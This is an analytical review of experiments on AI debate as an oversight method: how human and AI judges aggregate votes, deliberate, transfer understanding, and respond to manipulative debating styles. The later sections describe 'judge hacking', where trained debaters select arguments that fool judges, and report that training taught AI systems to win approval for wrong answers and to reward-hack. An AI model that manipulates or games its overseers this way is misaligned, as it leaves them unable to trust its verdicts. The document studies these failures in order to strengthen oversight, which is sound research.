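If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (21.6% for all three being right plus 43.2% for exactly two). If each is right 43% of the time, the majority is right 39.6% of the time (8.0% plus 31.6%). Voting strengthens whichever answer is more common, so it amplifies a shared misconception as readily as shared knowledge. The effect is stronger in larger panels. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second.

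Majority voting can make a panel less accurate than a single judge even when judges are right more than half the time on average, because voting lowers accuracy on questions that judges usually get wrong. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of three independent judges is then right 97.2% of the time on the easier half and 21.6% of the time on the harder half, for an average of 59.4%.

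Voting also loses its value if judges copy each other. If two judges copy a third who is right 60% of the time, all three agree, but their answer is still right only 60% of the time. When three independent judges with the same accuracy all agree, their answer is right 77% of the time. An overseer who sees only the final answers can't tell these two cases apart.

Keeping judges apart doesn't make them completely independent. If they all read the same debate, one convincing false claim may mislead all of them. An experimenter can reduce this problem by generating several debates on the same question and giving each judge a different one.

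### Estimate, talk, estimate

Researchers usually measure what a discussion adds with the estimate-talk-estimate procedure. Each judge privately records an answer and a confidence rating, the judges talk, and each judge privately answers again. In a debate experiment, judges also need to answer before the debate, so each answers three times.

The experimenter should compare the judges' vote after discussion with the majority vote of their earlier, independent answers. Comparing it with the average judge's accuracy overstates the benefit of discussion. Suppose the average judge is right 60% of the time and groups of three are right 65% of the time after talking. A majority vote of three such judges, answering independently, would be right 64.8% of the time, so discussion added about 0.2 percentage points rather than 5.

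The Delphi method replaces conversation with written messages. Usually, experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with it in 1963. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith write in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) that the method was meant to let people learn from each other with less pressure to conform, but that early research on such methods often produced conflicting results. For debate judges, anonymity would make it harder for one forceful person to dominate, though several rounds of messages take longer than a conversation.

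### Does it help to know what others think?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders were recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students took part in groups of 12, but they sat in separate cubicles and couldn't talk. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for close estimates. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

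Seeing other people's estimates made the students' estimates converge but did not significantly reduce the error of their collective estimate. The students also became more confident. The correct answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, so anyone relying on the group would have been misled about how uncertain the answer was.

A mathematical identity helps to explain how people can agree more without the group becoming more accurate:

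squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between individual estimates and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors average 1,500, and their diversity is 1,400. If they all see the average and adopt it, the individual errors fall to 100 and the diversity to zero, but the group is still wrong by 10.

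Most individuals in this example have improved, and Becker and colleagues note that Farrell found, in a reply, the same kind of benefit in Lorenz and colleagues' own experiment. Whether social influence helps therefore depends on how the overseer uses the answers. An overseer who relies on a single judge benefits, but one who averages the answers gains nothing and loses the warning that widely spread estimates would have provided.

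Lorenz and colleagues' students saw numbers without reasons, whereas participants in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) could talk to each other. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people each answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Afterward, they answered all eight alone again.

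In the main analysis, which used the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because on the four questions that people hadn't discussed, their new estimates reduced the error of the average by less than 3%. In a smaller follow-up experiment, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments.

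But a single group's answer was not detectably better than the average of its five members' first estimates. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. Discussion made the answers within a group more alike but made the groups differ more from each other, and averaging across groups could cancel some of their errors. An overseer who wanted the same benefit would need several separate groups of judges instead of one panel.

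Both experiments asked for numbers, which people can average, but debate judges usually have to choose between two answers and can't vote for a compromise. Becker and colleagues gave two-choice questions to groups of 20 people, who could change their answers after seeing how the others had voted. Groups that started with a correct majority became 9.3 percentage points more accurate, and groups that started with a wrong majority became 6.3 points less accurate. In one group, support for the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%.

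People who started out wrong were more likely to change their answers than people who started out right (21% versus 13%), but not by enough to outweigh the majority's influence. Participants saw votes but no arguments, so the experiment is better evidence about conformity than about deliberation.

Becker and colleagues also show that discussion can make a group's vote less accurate while making its average belief more accurate. Suppose five judges give the true statement probabilities of 5%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 60%. The average is 38%, and two judges would vote for the statement. After talking, they give it 35%, 40%, 45%, 45% and 55%. The average has risen to 44%, but only one judge would now vote for the statement. An experimenter who recorded only votes or only probabilities would miss one of these changes.

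Starting opinions seem to matter in general. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depended partly on how the first estimates were distributed. An experimenter who doesn't record the first estimates can't tell whether a result is likely to carry over to another group.

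### Facts that groups fail to mention

Discussion should be most useful when each person knows something the others don't. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested this by having groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good points and four bad ones.

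In 18 groups, every student read all the facts. Two-thirds of these students favoured A before talking, and 83% of the groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. The four students in each group still had every fact between them, and the researchers had warned them that others might know things they didn't. Yet only 18% of these groups chose A.

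The students had privately recorded their preferences before talking, so Stasser and Titus could see that discussion changed very little. In 47 of the groups, one candidate started with more support than any other, and that candidate won in 43 of them. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided information happened to include at least two students who already favoured A. From the final decisions alone, it would have looked as if these groups had discovered A's merits by talking.

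One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After discussion, students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but not significantly more of the bad points.

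Later research suggests that repeating familiar facts is not the main problem. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all their members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that not everyone knew. Mojzisch and Schulz‐Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, similarly conclude that groups exchange too little information overall, and that favouring facts everyone already knows isn't what limits them.

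Unlike these students, judges who have read the same debate already share most of the relevant information. But each may have background knowledge the others lack or have noticed a flaw the others missed. An experimenter could ask each judge to write down a few reasons for their judgment before the discussion, then count how many of the reasons listed by only one judge came up. This would show whether a discussion failed because no judge knew anything useful or because a judge who did kept quiet.

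### Debate judges who talked afterwards

Carro and colleagues tested whether discussion helps debate judges. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in text chats of two to four. One of the researchers opened each chat, encouraged everyone to contribute, and closed it after 3 to 10 minutes. Another 105 people each chatted with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they would talk to people or AI models. Groups didn't have to agree, and each person gave a final answer alone. The table shows the percentage of people who were right at each stage.

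| | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People talking to people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People talking to two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

In the human groups, accuracy rose by 11 points after the debate and hardly changed after the discussion. If Carro and colleagues had recorded only the first and last answers, they would have found a gain of 10 points and could easily have attributed some of it to the discussion.

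The percentages imply that talking corrected six of the 127 people and misled seven. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −6 to 5 points. It doesn't account for people in the same chat influencing each other, and doing so would change it somewhat. A large benefit from these discussions is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Among people who talked to AI models, nine switched from a wrong answer to a right one after the discussion and six did the reverse, a gain of 3 points (confidence interval about −4 to 10). However, these discussions were closer to a second debate than to deliberation. The researchers told each AI model which of the two statements to argue for, in messages of up to 50 words, so the models weren't judges who had reached their own conclusions. The models also couldn't form a majority against the person.

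People became about 5 points more confident on a 0 to 100 scale during both kinds of discussion. This resembles what Lorenz and colleagues found, although here people exchanged reasons as well as answers. The discussions may have added so little accuracy because everyone in a chat had read the same debate, or because a few minutes among strangers isn't long enough, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

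People also answered between the debate and the discussion, which gives a better estimate of what debate does for a single judge. Until the discussion began, these 232 people had followed the same procedure as the 92 in the single-judge experiment, where accuracy rose by 16.3 points. It rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points in the two groups here, and these differences could be due to chance. Across all three groups, 58 of 324 people went from a wrong answer to the right one after the debate and 25 went the other way, a gain of 10 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 16.

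### Votes by people who never voted together

Carro and colleagues also report results for simulated majority votes, which have the highest headline figures of any of their procedures with several judges. After collecting their data, the researchers sorted 216 of the 324 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. They used the answers people gave before any discussion, so nobody in a group had influenced anyone else.

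The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are 19.4 points, almost twice the gain for a single judge.

Most of that gain came from individuals changing their minds. The debate led 43 of the 216 people to switch from a wrong answer to the right one and 15 to switch from right to wrong, which raised average individual accuracy by 13 points. Voting then magnified the change. When individual accuracy is near 50%, each additional point adds about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a three-person vote, so a 13-point gain becomes about 19 points.

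Measuring what voting itself added requires comparing the accuracy of the vote after the debate with the average accuracy of individuals at the same stage. Carro and colleagues give only the changes for the 216 voters, but 58.6% of all 324 people were right after the debate. Using that figure, voting added about 4 percentage points. The formula predicts the same gain, since three independent judges with 58.6% accuracy would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time.

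However, the voters may not have been typical of the 324. If they started with the same average accuracy as all 324 (48.5%), their gain of 13 points would have taken them to 61.4%, and voting would have added only about 1 point. Chance could also move a result from 72 groups by 11 points in either direction. The researchers could have reduced this uncertainty slightly by averaging over every possible group of three people who read the same debate, instead of using one set of groups.

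Before the debate, voting seems to have lowered accuracy, since 43.1% of majorities were right compared with 48.5% of individuals. The next table divides the results by general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. It compares individuals who held the true or false belief with groups in which most members held the same belief. The figures for individuals are calculated from the published percentages.

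| General belief | Individuals before | Vote before | Individuals after | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 64.6% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 83.3% |
| False | 28.0% | 19.4% | 44.1% | 41.7% |

In every case, the vote is further from 50% than the individuals are, as the formula predicts. The comparison is rough because there were only 36 groups of each kind and some may have included a person with the other belief. But it suggests that voting amplified a shared misconception. Debate corrected many of the people with the false belief, but too few for a vote to help them.

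Confidence weighting is meant to let a judge who knows the answer outvote two who are guessing. In the simplest version, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge at 90 outvotes two at 40. This helps if confident judges are right more often, as they were to some extent after these debates.

Weighting votes by confidence made little difference. It produced two more correct verdicts among the 72 groups before the debate, and two more afterwards. The average rating after the debate was about 68, and two judges with that rating outvote a judge who enters 100. Weighting by log-odds would give confident judges much more influence, but it requires the ratings to be real probabilities, and these were not. With either method, judges should give their ratings before they talk, because discussion raised people's confidence without making them reliably more accurate.

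## Does a rise in accuracy show that the judge understands more?

A single judge's verdict or a vote among several judges can become more accurate even if none of them could explain the answer. A judge who picks the right statement after a debate may have learned why it is true, or may only have found one debater more convincing.

The debate about US policy on supersonic flight can show the difference. One of Carro and colleagues' AI debaters argued that the United States banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973 because of sonic booms, which kept Concorde off profitable coast-to-coast routes. Suppose two judges read this and both choose the true statement, and the experimenter then asks whether the ban stopped Concorde from flying between London and New York. A judge who followed the argument can work out that it didn't, because Concorde could fly faster than sound over the ocean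 and slow down before it reached land. A judge who only remembers that America banned supersonic airliners will probably get this wrong.

This is a transfer question. The debate doesn't state the answer, so judges have to work it out from what they learned. Some people will already know that Concorde flew to New York, so the experimenter also has to ask the same question of people who haven't read the debate.

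### A new question for students

Teachers have the same problem when students discuss a question in class. In peer instruction, students answer a multiple-choice question alone, discuss it with their neighbours, and answer it again. More of them usually get it right after talking, but they may have copied whoever seemed to know. In 2009, Michelle Smith and colleagues tested for this in a university genetics course with 350 students. After the discussion, students worked alone on a new question that tested the same concept with a different story.

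In *Article*, Bruff (2009) reports the averages for 16 such pairs of questions. Students answered the original question correctly 52% of the time alone and 68% after discussion, and the new question 73% of the time. The table divides every 100 students by how they answered the original question. The 44% comes from Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*, and the top row follows from the other figures by subtraction.

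| Original question | Students | Right on the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 52 | 45 (87%) |
| Wrong alone, right after discussion | 20 | 16 (77%) |
| Wrong both times | 28 | 12 (44%) |

The 20 students in the middle row could have copied. If they had copied without learning anything, they would have had to guess on the new question, and with four options about 25% would have been right. In fact 77% were right, which, corrected for guessing, suggests that about 69% knew how to answer it. Scheffer also reports that some groups reached the right answer although none of their members had known it beforehand, so those students had nobody to copy from.

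This is good evidence that students learned something, but the discussion may not account for all of it. The students who were wrong both times also did better than chance on the new question. Perhaps the discussion had started to make sense to them by then, or perhaps seeing another question on the same concept helped. The same thing could have helped the 20 corrected students. Bruff suggests a control group that spends the same time thinking about the original question alone.

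Scores rose more on hard questions, from 16% alone to 32% after discussion and 54% on the new question. Some of the rise from 32% to 54% is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers classed a pair of questions as hard when students did badly on the original one, and the new one may have been easier.

Porter, Bailey Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Instruction*, repeated the experiment in two computing courses with tighter controls. They tossed a coin to decide which question in each pair came first. Students answered alone in silence, and they didn't see the correct answer to the original question or a chart of the class's votes before answering the new one. In one course, 20% of all students answered incorrectly alone, then correctly both after discussion and on the new question. The share was 13% in the other course and 16% in genetics. Unlike in genetics, scores usually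 dropped somewhat from the vote after discussion to the new question, but they stayed above the scores for students answering alone.

In one of these courses, students did about equally well on two topics after discussion, but they could apply what they had learned to the new question on only one of them. Porter and colleagues suspect that talking about the other topic had confused some students who started out right. Without the new question, a teacher could have concluded that the students understood both topics.

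It is hard to write two questions that test the same thing. Porter and colleagues mention the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs according to fixed rules. People find a logically identical version, in which the discs stay put and change size, about twice as hard. Someone who fails a transfer question may therefore understand the concept but not recognise it. Passing one is also limited evidence of understanding, because, as Bruff points out, students who can use a concept just after discussing it may not know when to use it in an exam covering many concepts, or may have forgotten it weeks later.

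A class also has a teacher who can explain the answer at the end. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011) found that discussion followed by an explanation worked substantially better than either alone. Judges could get such an explanation in a debate experiment, but not when nobody else can answer the question.

### Debate judges and a related question

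Carro and colleagues tried something similar with 89 judges. Each judge answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same general topic. After the debate about US policy, for example, the related question was about an accident in 2000. Judges had to say whether it happened on a commercial flight and disrupted the market, or happened on a test flight and showed that supersonic aircraft weren't feasible.

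Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer to related questions, which may be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

The score on the related question, 52 correct answers out of 89, could easily be luck. People who guessed would score at least that far from 50% about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%. After correction for multiple tests, the *p*-value is 1.0.

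Judges also answered different questions before and after the debate, so the rise of 7.9 points combines any effect of the debate with any difference in difficulty. Carro and colleagues report that 20% of judges went from wrong to right and 12% from right to wrong. In the ordinary debate condition, those judges would have changed their answer to the same question, but here someone could be wrong about flight policy and right about the accident without changing their mind. A proper baseline would come from people who answered the related questions without reading a debate. The nearest substitute is judges' average accuracy before any help across all the human experiments, which was 48.5%. That would make the gain about 10 points, with a confidence interval from about −1 to 21.

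Carro and colleagues also compared these judges with those who answered the same question before and after a debate. Final accuracy was almost identical, at 58.4% for the related question and 57.6% for the same question. This is consistent with complete transfer, but the experiment was too small to show that the two scores are about the same. The confidence interval for the difference (same question minus related question) runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. If judges really score 57.6% on the same question, their true score on a related question could be as low as 44%, which is worse than guessing.

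The results also differ by what judges believed about the general topic. Judges who held the true general belief went from 73% to 71% accuracy. Those who held the false one went from 31% to 48%, so the whole improvement came from them. They may have learned that supersonic aircraft exist, but since they finished at about the level of guessing, they may only have come to doubt their old belief.

Even a clear success on these questions would be weak evidence of understanding. The researchers required the debaters to argue in line with the true or false general belief, and wrote the related questions so that this belief also pointed to an answer. A judge who accepted that supersonic airliners existed, for whatever reason, would tend to choose the right statement about the accident. So the questions are useful for testing whether a new belief affects other beliefs, but they can't distinguish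 a judge who knows why the belief is true from one who took the debater's word for it. The question about flying to New York could make that distinction, because the slogan "America banned supersonic airliners" points to the wrong answer.

A better experiment would follow the classroom design more closely. Judges would answer a question before and after the debate, then answer a transfer question. Carro and colleagues asked only a related question after the debate, so nobody knows which of the 89 judges the debate had corrected. A control group would spend the same time reading about an unrelated topic before answering the transfer question. An experimenter would need about 600 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 58% on that question. Ordinary debate corrected just 19 of 92 judges, so estimating corrected judges' success on a transfer question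 to within 10 points would take about 330 judges in total.

### Verdicts that follow style

If judges decide by what sounds convincing, a change of style should affect their verdicts even when the evidence stays the same. Liu and colleagues found this effect in their experiment with four detective stories, where verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side that used a manipulative style. They tested four such styles: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, and repeatedly tying the argument back to facts from the opening speeches. Estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself.

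The raw results are less even than the average suggests.

| Who used the manipulative style | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half of the difference between the bottom two rows. Compared with ordinary debates, the manipulative style helped the second speaker by 21 points and didn't help the first speaker. Some of this difference may be chance, since the 72 judges in the top row read only four different debates between them. Judges were also much more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and two stories could easily have been harder than the other two, so the order may not be the cause.

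Judges' confidence was not a reliable sign of their accuracy. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, so an overseer could not have relied on keeping only the confident verdicts. This doesn't show that confident judges do worse than chance, because a group of this size would have to score about 40% or lower to show that. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the manipulative debater, though the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048).

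Recognising the manipulation may help judges resist it. Of the 297 judges who saw a manipulated debate, 88 correctly identified the manipulative side. These 88 chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, judges answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The 88 were also no better than the others at finding the culprit.

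Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed an AI judge, so the 8.6-point figure probably overestimates the effect of a randomly chosen manipulation. But it may underestimate the effect a trained debater could have, because a developer's training process could try far more manipulations and select the ones that work on people.

The judges also gave only one verdict, at the end. The experiment can therefore show that style moved the average verdict, but not whether it changed the minds of judges who had been right or swayed those who had been undecided. The researchers could easily have found out by also recording a baseline judgment from each judge after the two opening speeches, which were the same in every version of a story and came before any manipulation.

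### Average accuracy and a debater trained to win

Average accuracy doesn't show the effect of the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues gave the manipulative style to the truthful side as often as to the dishonest side. Judges found the culprit 51% of the time in ordinary debates and 52% of the time in manipulated ones. The published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used the style and 43% when the dishonest side did. A dishonest debater trained to win would make the second case the usual one.

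Debaters might win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, a danger known as judge hacking. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), as Carro and colleagues summarise it, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that the accuracy that matters is the worst case across all the claims an adversary could steer a debate towards. Carro and colleagues accept that their own experiment measured only average accuracy. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and were not trained on the judges' verdicts.

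To see how much such training could matter, suppose that a judge falls for only 1% of the false arguments a debater might make. A debater who picks one at random will fool the judge 1% of the time. But if the debater can think of *n* independent arguments and has learned which ones work, the chance that at least one will succeed is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 15% for 16 arguments, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300, even though the judge is equally competent throughout. Real arguments aren't independent, and an honest opponent can expose some of the false ones, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly selecting among arguments can mislead a judge who is usually right.

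UK AISI researchers have proposed a rule that would let a debate tolerate some of the judge's errors. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true. Her opponent, Bob, may overrule the human judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions, and Alice can win only if her argument holds without those answers. As before, it is hard to decide which questions to count. If ε is a fraction of the questions people ordinarily meet, Bob could defeat a true statement by overruling only the few answers that Alice needs, as a commenter on the proposal pointed out. Developers can at least collect the questions that trained debaters raise, and experimenters could then test judges on those that have known answers.

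Some evidence suggests that training teaches AI systems to exploit judges. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many more wrong answers after the AI system had been trained to please people. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the result is similar when an AI model is the judge and is trained against its own verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems but also taught the debaters to hack the judge.

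Encouragingly, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking (high scores for work that doesn't deserve them) than under standard training with AI feedback. Rules in the judge's prompt can block particular tricks. One of the paper's prompts requires the AI judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relies on an advanced published result without proving it. A debater might cite a theorem that doesn't exist, and this rule means the judge doesn't have to decide whether the citation sounds plausible. But the study compared two ways of training with an AI judge, so it provides little evidence about how well human judges would resist such tricks.

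### Does oversight need judges who understand?

A defender of debate could reply that this asks too much of the judge. Oversight needs the judge to reach correct verdicts, not to learn from the debate. Training uses only the verdict, and the next question will have its own debate, so the judge doesn't need to carry any understanding from one debate to the next.

The theory behind debate supports this reply. In the example about counting prime numbers, the judge only had to check the last step, whether a single number was prime. That judge would give the right verdict without learning how to count primes, and would fail a transfer question about counting them. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate does not require judges to improve, so a poor result on a transfer question is not enough reason to reject a debate procedure.

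But the reply holds only if verdicts stay correct, and an experimenter's answer key shows only that they were correct in the experiment. Judges may have been right because they checked a decisive step, or because the truthful debater happened to be more persuasive. Accuracy is the same in both cases until someone trains the debaters to persuade. That training could mislead a judge who chose the more confident speaker, but not the judge of the prime-number debate, because no amount of eloquence makes a composite number prime.

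So judges don't need to understand the subject, but they do need to check something that a liar can't fake. *When does debate help a weak judge* recommends a similar test before using debate to label training data, to find out whether the judge uses a critique to verify the answer or treats the critique as testimony.

Judges' stated reasons give some indication of what they understand. Liu and colleagues sorted 242 written explanations and found that judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. The difference depended heavily on the story. In a case about a stolen necklace, where heel marks were an important clue, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a case about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. No kind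 of reasoning reliably protected judges from the manipulative styles. Explanations written after the verdict may also describe reasons that had little influence on it.

Changing the arguments would be a better test. An experimenter could replace the decisive step in a sound argument with a false one, keep the style the same, and show the two versions to different judges. Suppose 80% of judges accept the sound version. If only 40% accept the false version, many judges are checking the step. If 75% accept it, most are trusting the debater, even if their verdicts have been accurate so far.

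## Can AI judges stand in for people in these measurements?

Showing different versions of an argument to different judges takes hundreds of people, and a full Solomon design can take thousands, so many researchers use AI models as judges. They usually choose models weaker than the debaters to imitate the gap between a person and a more capable AI system. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

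*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early study of this kind. It used AI judges to save money and run experiments faster, and made about 5 million calls to AI models. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, except with the weakest judge. On other questions, it helped a little or not at all.

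Those models are long out of date, but the researchers suggested an explanation that still matters. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. An AI judge could then do badly for a reason that doesn't apply to people. The study couldn't test this because no people took part.

Thousands of AI decisions can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Carro and colleagues' 75,000 decisions came from only eight models. Researchers can use them to measure precisely how GPT-5.2 behaves, but eight models are a small sample of AI judges.

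### What does a model know before the debate?

Few people know much about the topics Carro and colleagues used, but many of the facts were probably in the models' training data. When the researchers asked the questions directly, the five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of them correctly. A model's pre-debate judgment therefore mostly measures recall from training, and a debate has few mistakes to correct.

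The table compares these models with the people who judged a debate alone. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
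| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the decline was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.068).

According to the paper's title, people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. Part of that contrast comes from differences in the judges' starting accuracy. Claude switched from right answers to wrong ones at almost exactly the same rate as people did, but it started with far more right answers. If people had started at 85% accuracy and switched at their observed rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points. If Claude had started at 41%, debate would have raised its accuracy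 by about 6 points, and GPT-5.2's would have risen by about 25. These figures are illustrative, and each model's correction rate is based on only 14 to 30 mistakes. Still, the raw gains exaggerate how differently people and models responded to debate.

Three small open models did worse. They began at 68% to 74% accuracy and all declined, but only the drop for Google's Gemma, from 72% to 48%, was significant. Much of the problem was the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Meta's Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. Llama had averaged 74% beforehand, so an experimenter who always put the argument for the true statement first would have reported that debate helped it.

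### Giving a model a false belief

To study how debate affects mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues had to make the models mistaken, which they did through prompts. They told the model that it was a judge with a certain belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and that it should respond "authentically from this perspective". After the debate, they told it to rely only on this belief and the arguments, and to ignore its general knowledge. It could revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

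The next table shows accuracy before and after the debate. The people in the last row held the beliefs already.

| Judge | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 94.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% |
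| People | 61.7% to 70.2% | 20.0% to 44.4% |

Claude's accuracy fell from 85% to 13% when it was instructed to hold false beliefs, but it hadn't forgotten the facts. It was role-playing, and a model that does this well should keep defending the false belief, so the drop doesn't show that mistaken AI judges are stubborn. GPT-5.2 is the clearest example, because debate corrected 43% of its own mistakes but made it less accurate when it was instructed to hold a false belief. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have interpreted the instructions as contradictory, and that some of the results may reflect how the models follow instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

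The models' confidence fits this explanation. In the panel experiments, answers that matched the assigned belief carried about 10 more points of confidence than answers that didn't, while being correct added only 3.5. An experimenter could test the explanation by dropping the role after the debate and asking the same model which statement is true. If it immediately gives the right answer, it didn't hold the mistaken belief that the debate was meant to correct.

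Carro and colleagues also tried to change the models' beliefs without an instruction. They adjusted the internal activity of the three small open models to resemble that of a character likely to hold the belief, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. This barely worked for false beliefs in two of the models, which still chose the true statement about 65% of the time. It worked better in Gemma, but it also made Gemma less accurate when the character was supposed to hold the true belief.

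A cleaner approach is to use questions whose answers the model can't know, as Khan and colleagues did by asking about stories hidden from the judges. Debate helped their AI judges a lot. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing information, and less when it must overturn a belief. That is plausible, but assigned beliefs are a poor way to test it.

### Panels of AI judges

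The same difficulty affects Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of three or seven AI judges. The researchers gave a narrow majority of each panel either the true or the false general belief. When three copies of Claude voted without talking, the majority vote was right in 95% of panels where most judges had the true belief and 12% where most had the false one. The researchers had largely decided the vote by assigning the beliefs, so it isn't surprising that seven copies did no better than three.

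The copies tended to conform when they discussed the debate. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time.

Forcing agreement also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 44%. Carro and colleagues attribute this to conformity, but their scoring may explain much of it. About 16 of the 386 panels never agreed, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Correct verdicts fell by only 19 in total. If most of the deadlocked panels had a correct majority before they talked, most of the loss came from failing to reach a verdict, and an overseer could avoid that by taking a vote.

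Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but lowered it from 51% to 48% in panels made up only of Claude. Diversity may explain the difference, but the mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions and followed the false-belief instruction less closely. More of their judges therefore started with the right answer, and conformity is less harmful when the majority is right. People changed their answers much less in discussion than Claude's minority judges did, so results from these panels may not apply to human groups.

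### Imitating particular people

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tried to make AI judges resemble its human participants. The researchers gave GPT-4o a participant's age, education, politics and other details, and their answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. These persona judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew the persona, and 77.3% when they didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

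The paper presents the persona judges' higher score as a reason to consider using them for oversight. But a judge that scores 8 points higher than people is a poor stand-in for them. Although GPT-4o without a persona matches the human average almost exactly, that doesn't show that it judged individual debates as people did.

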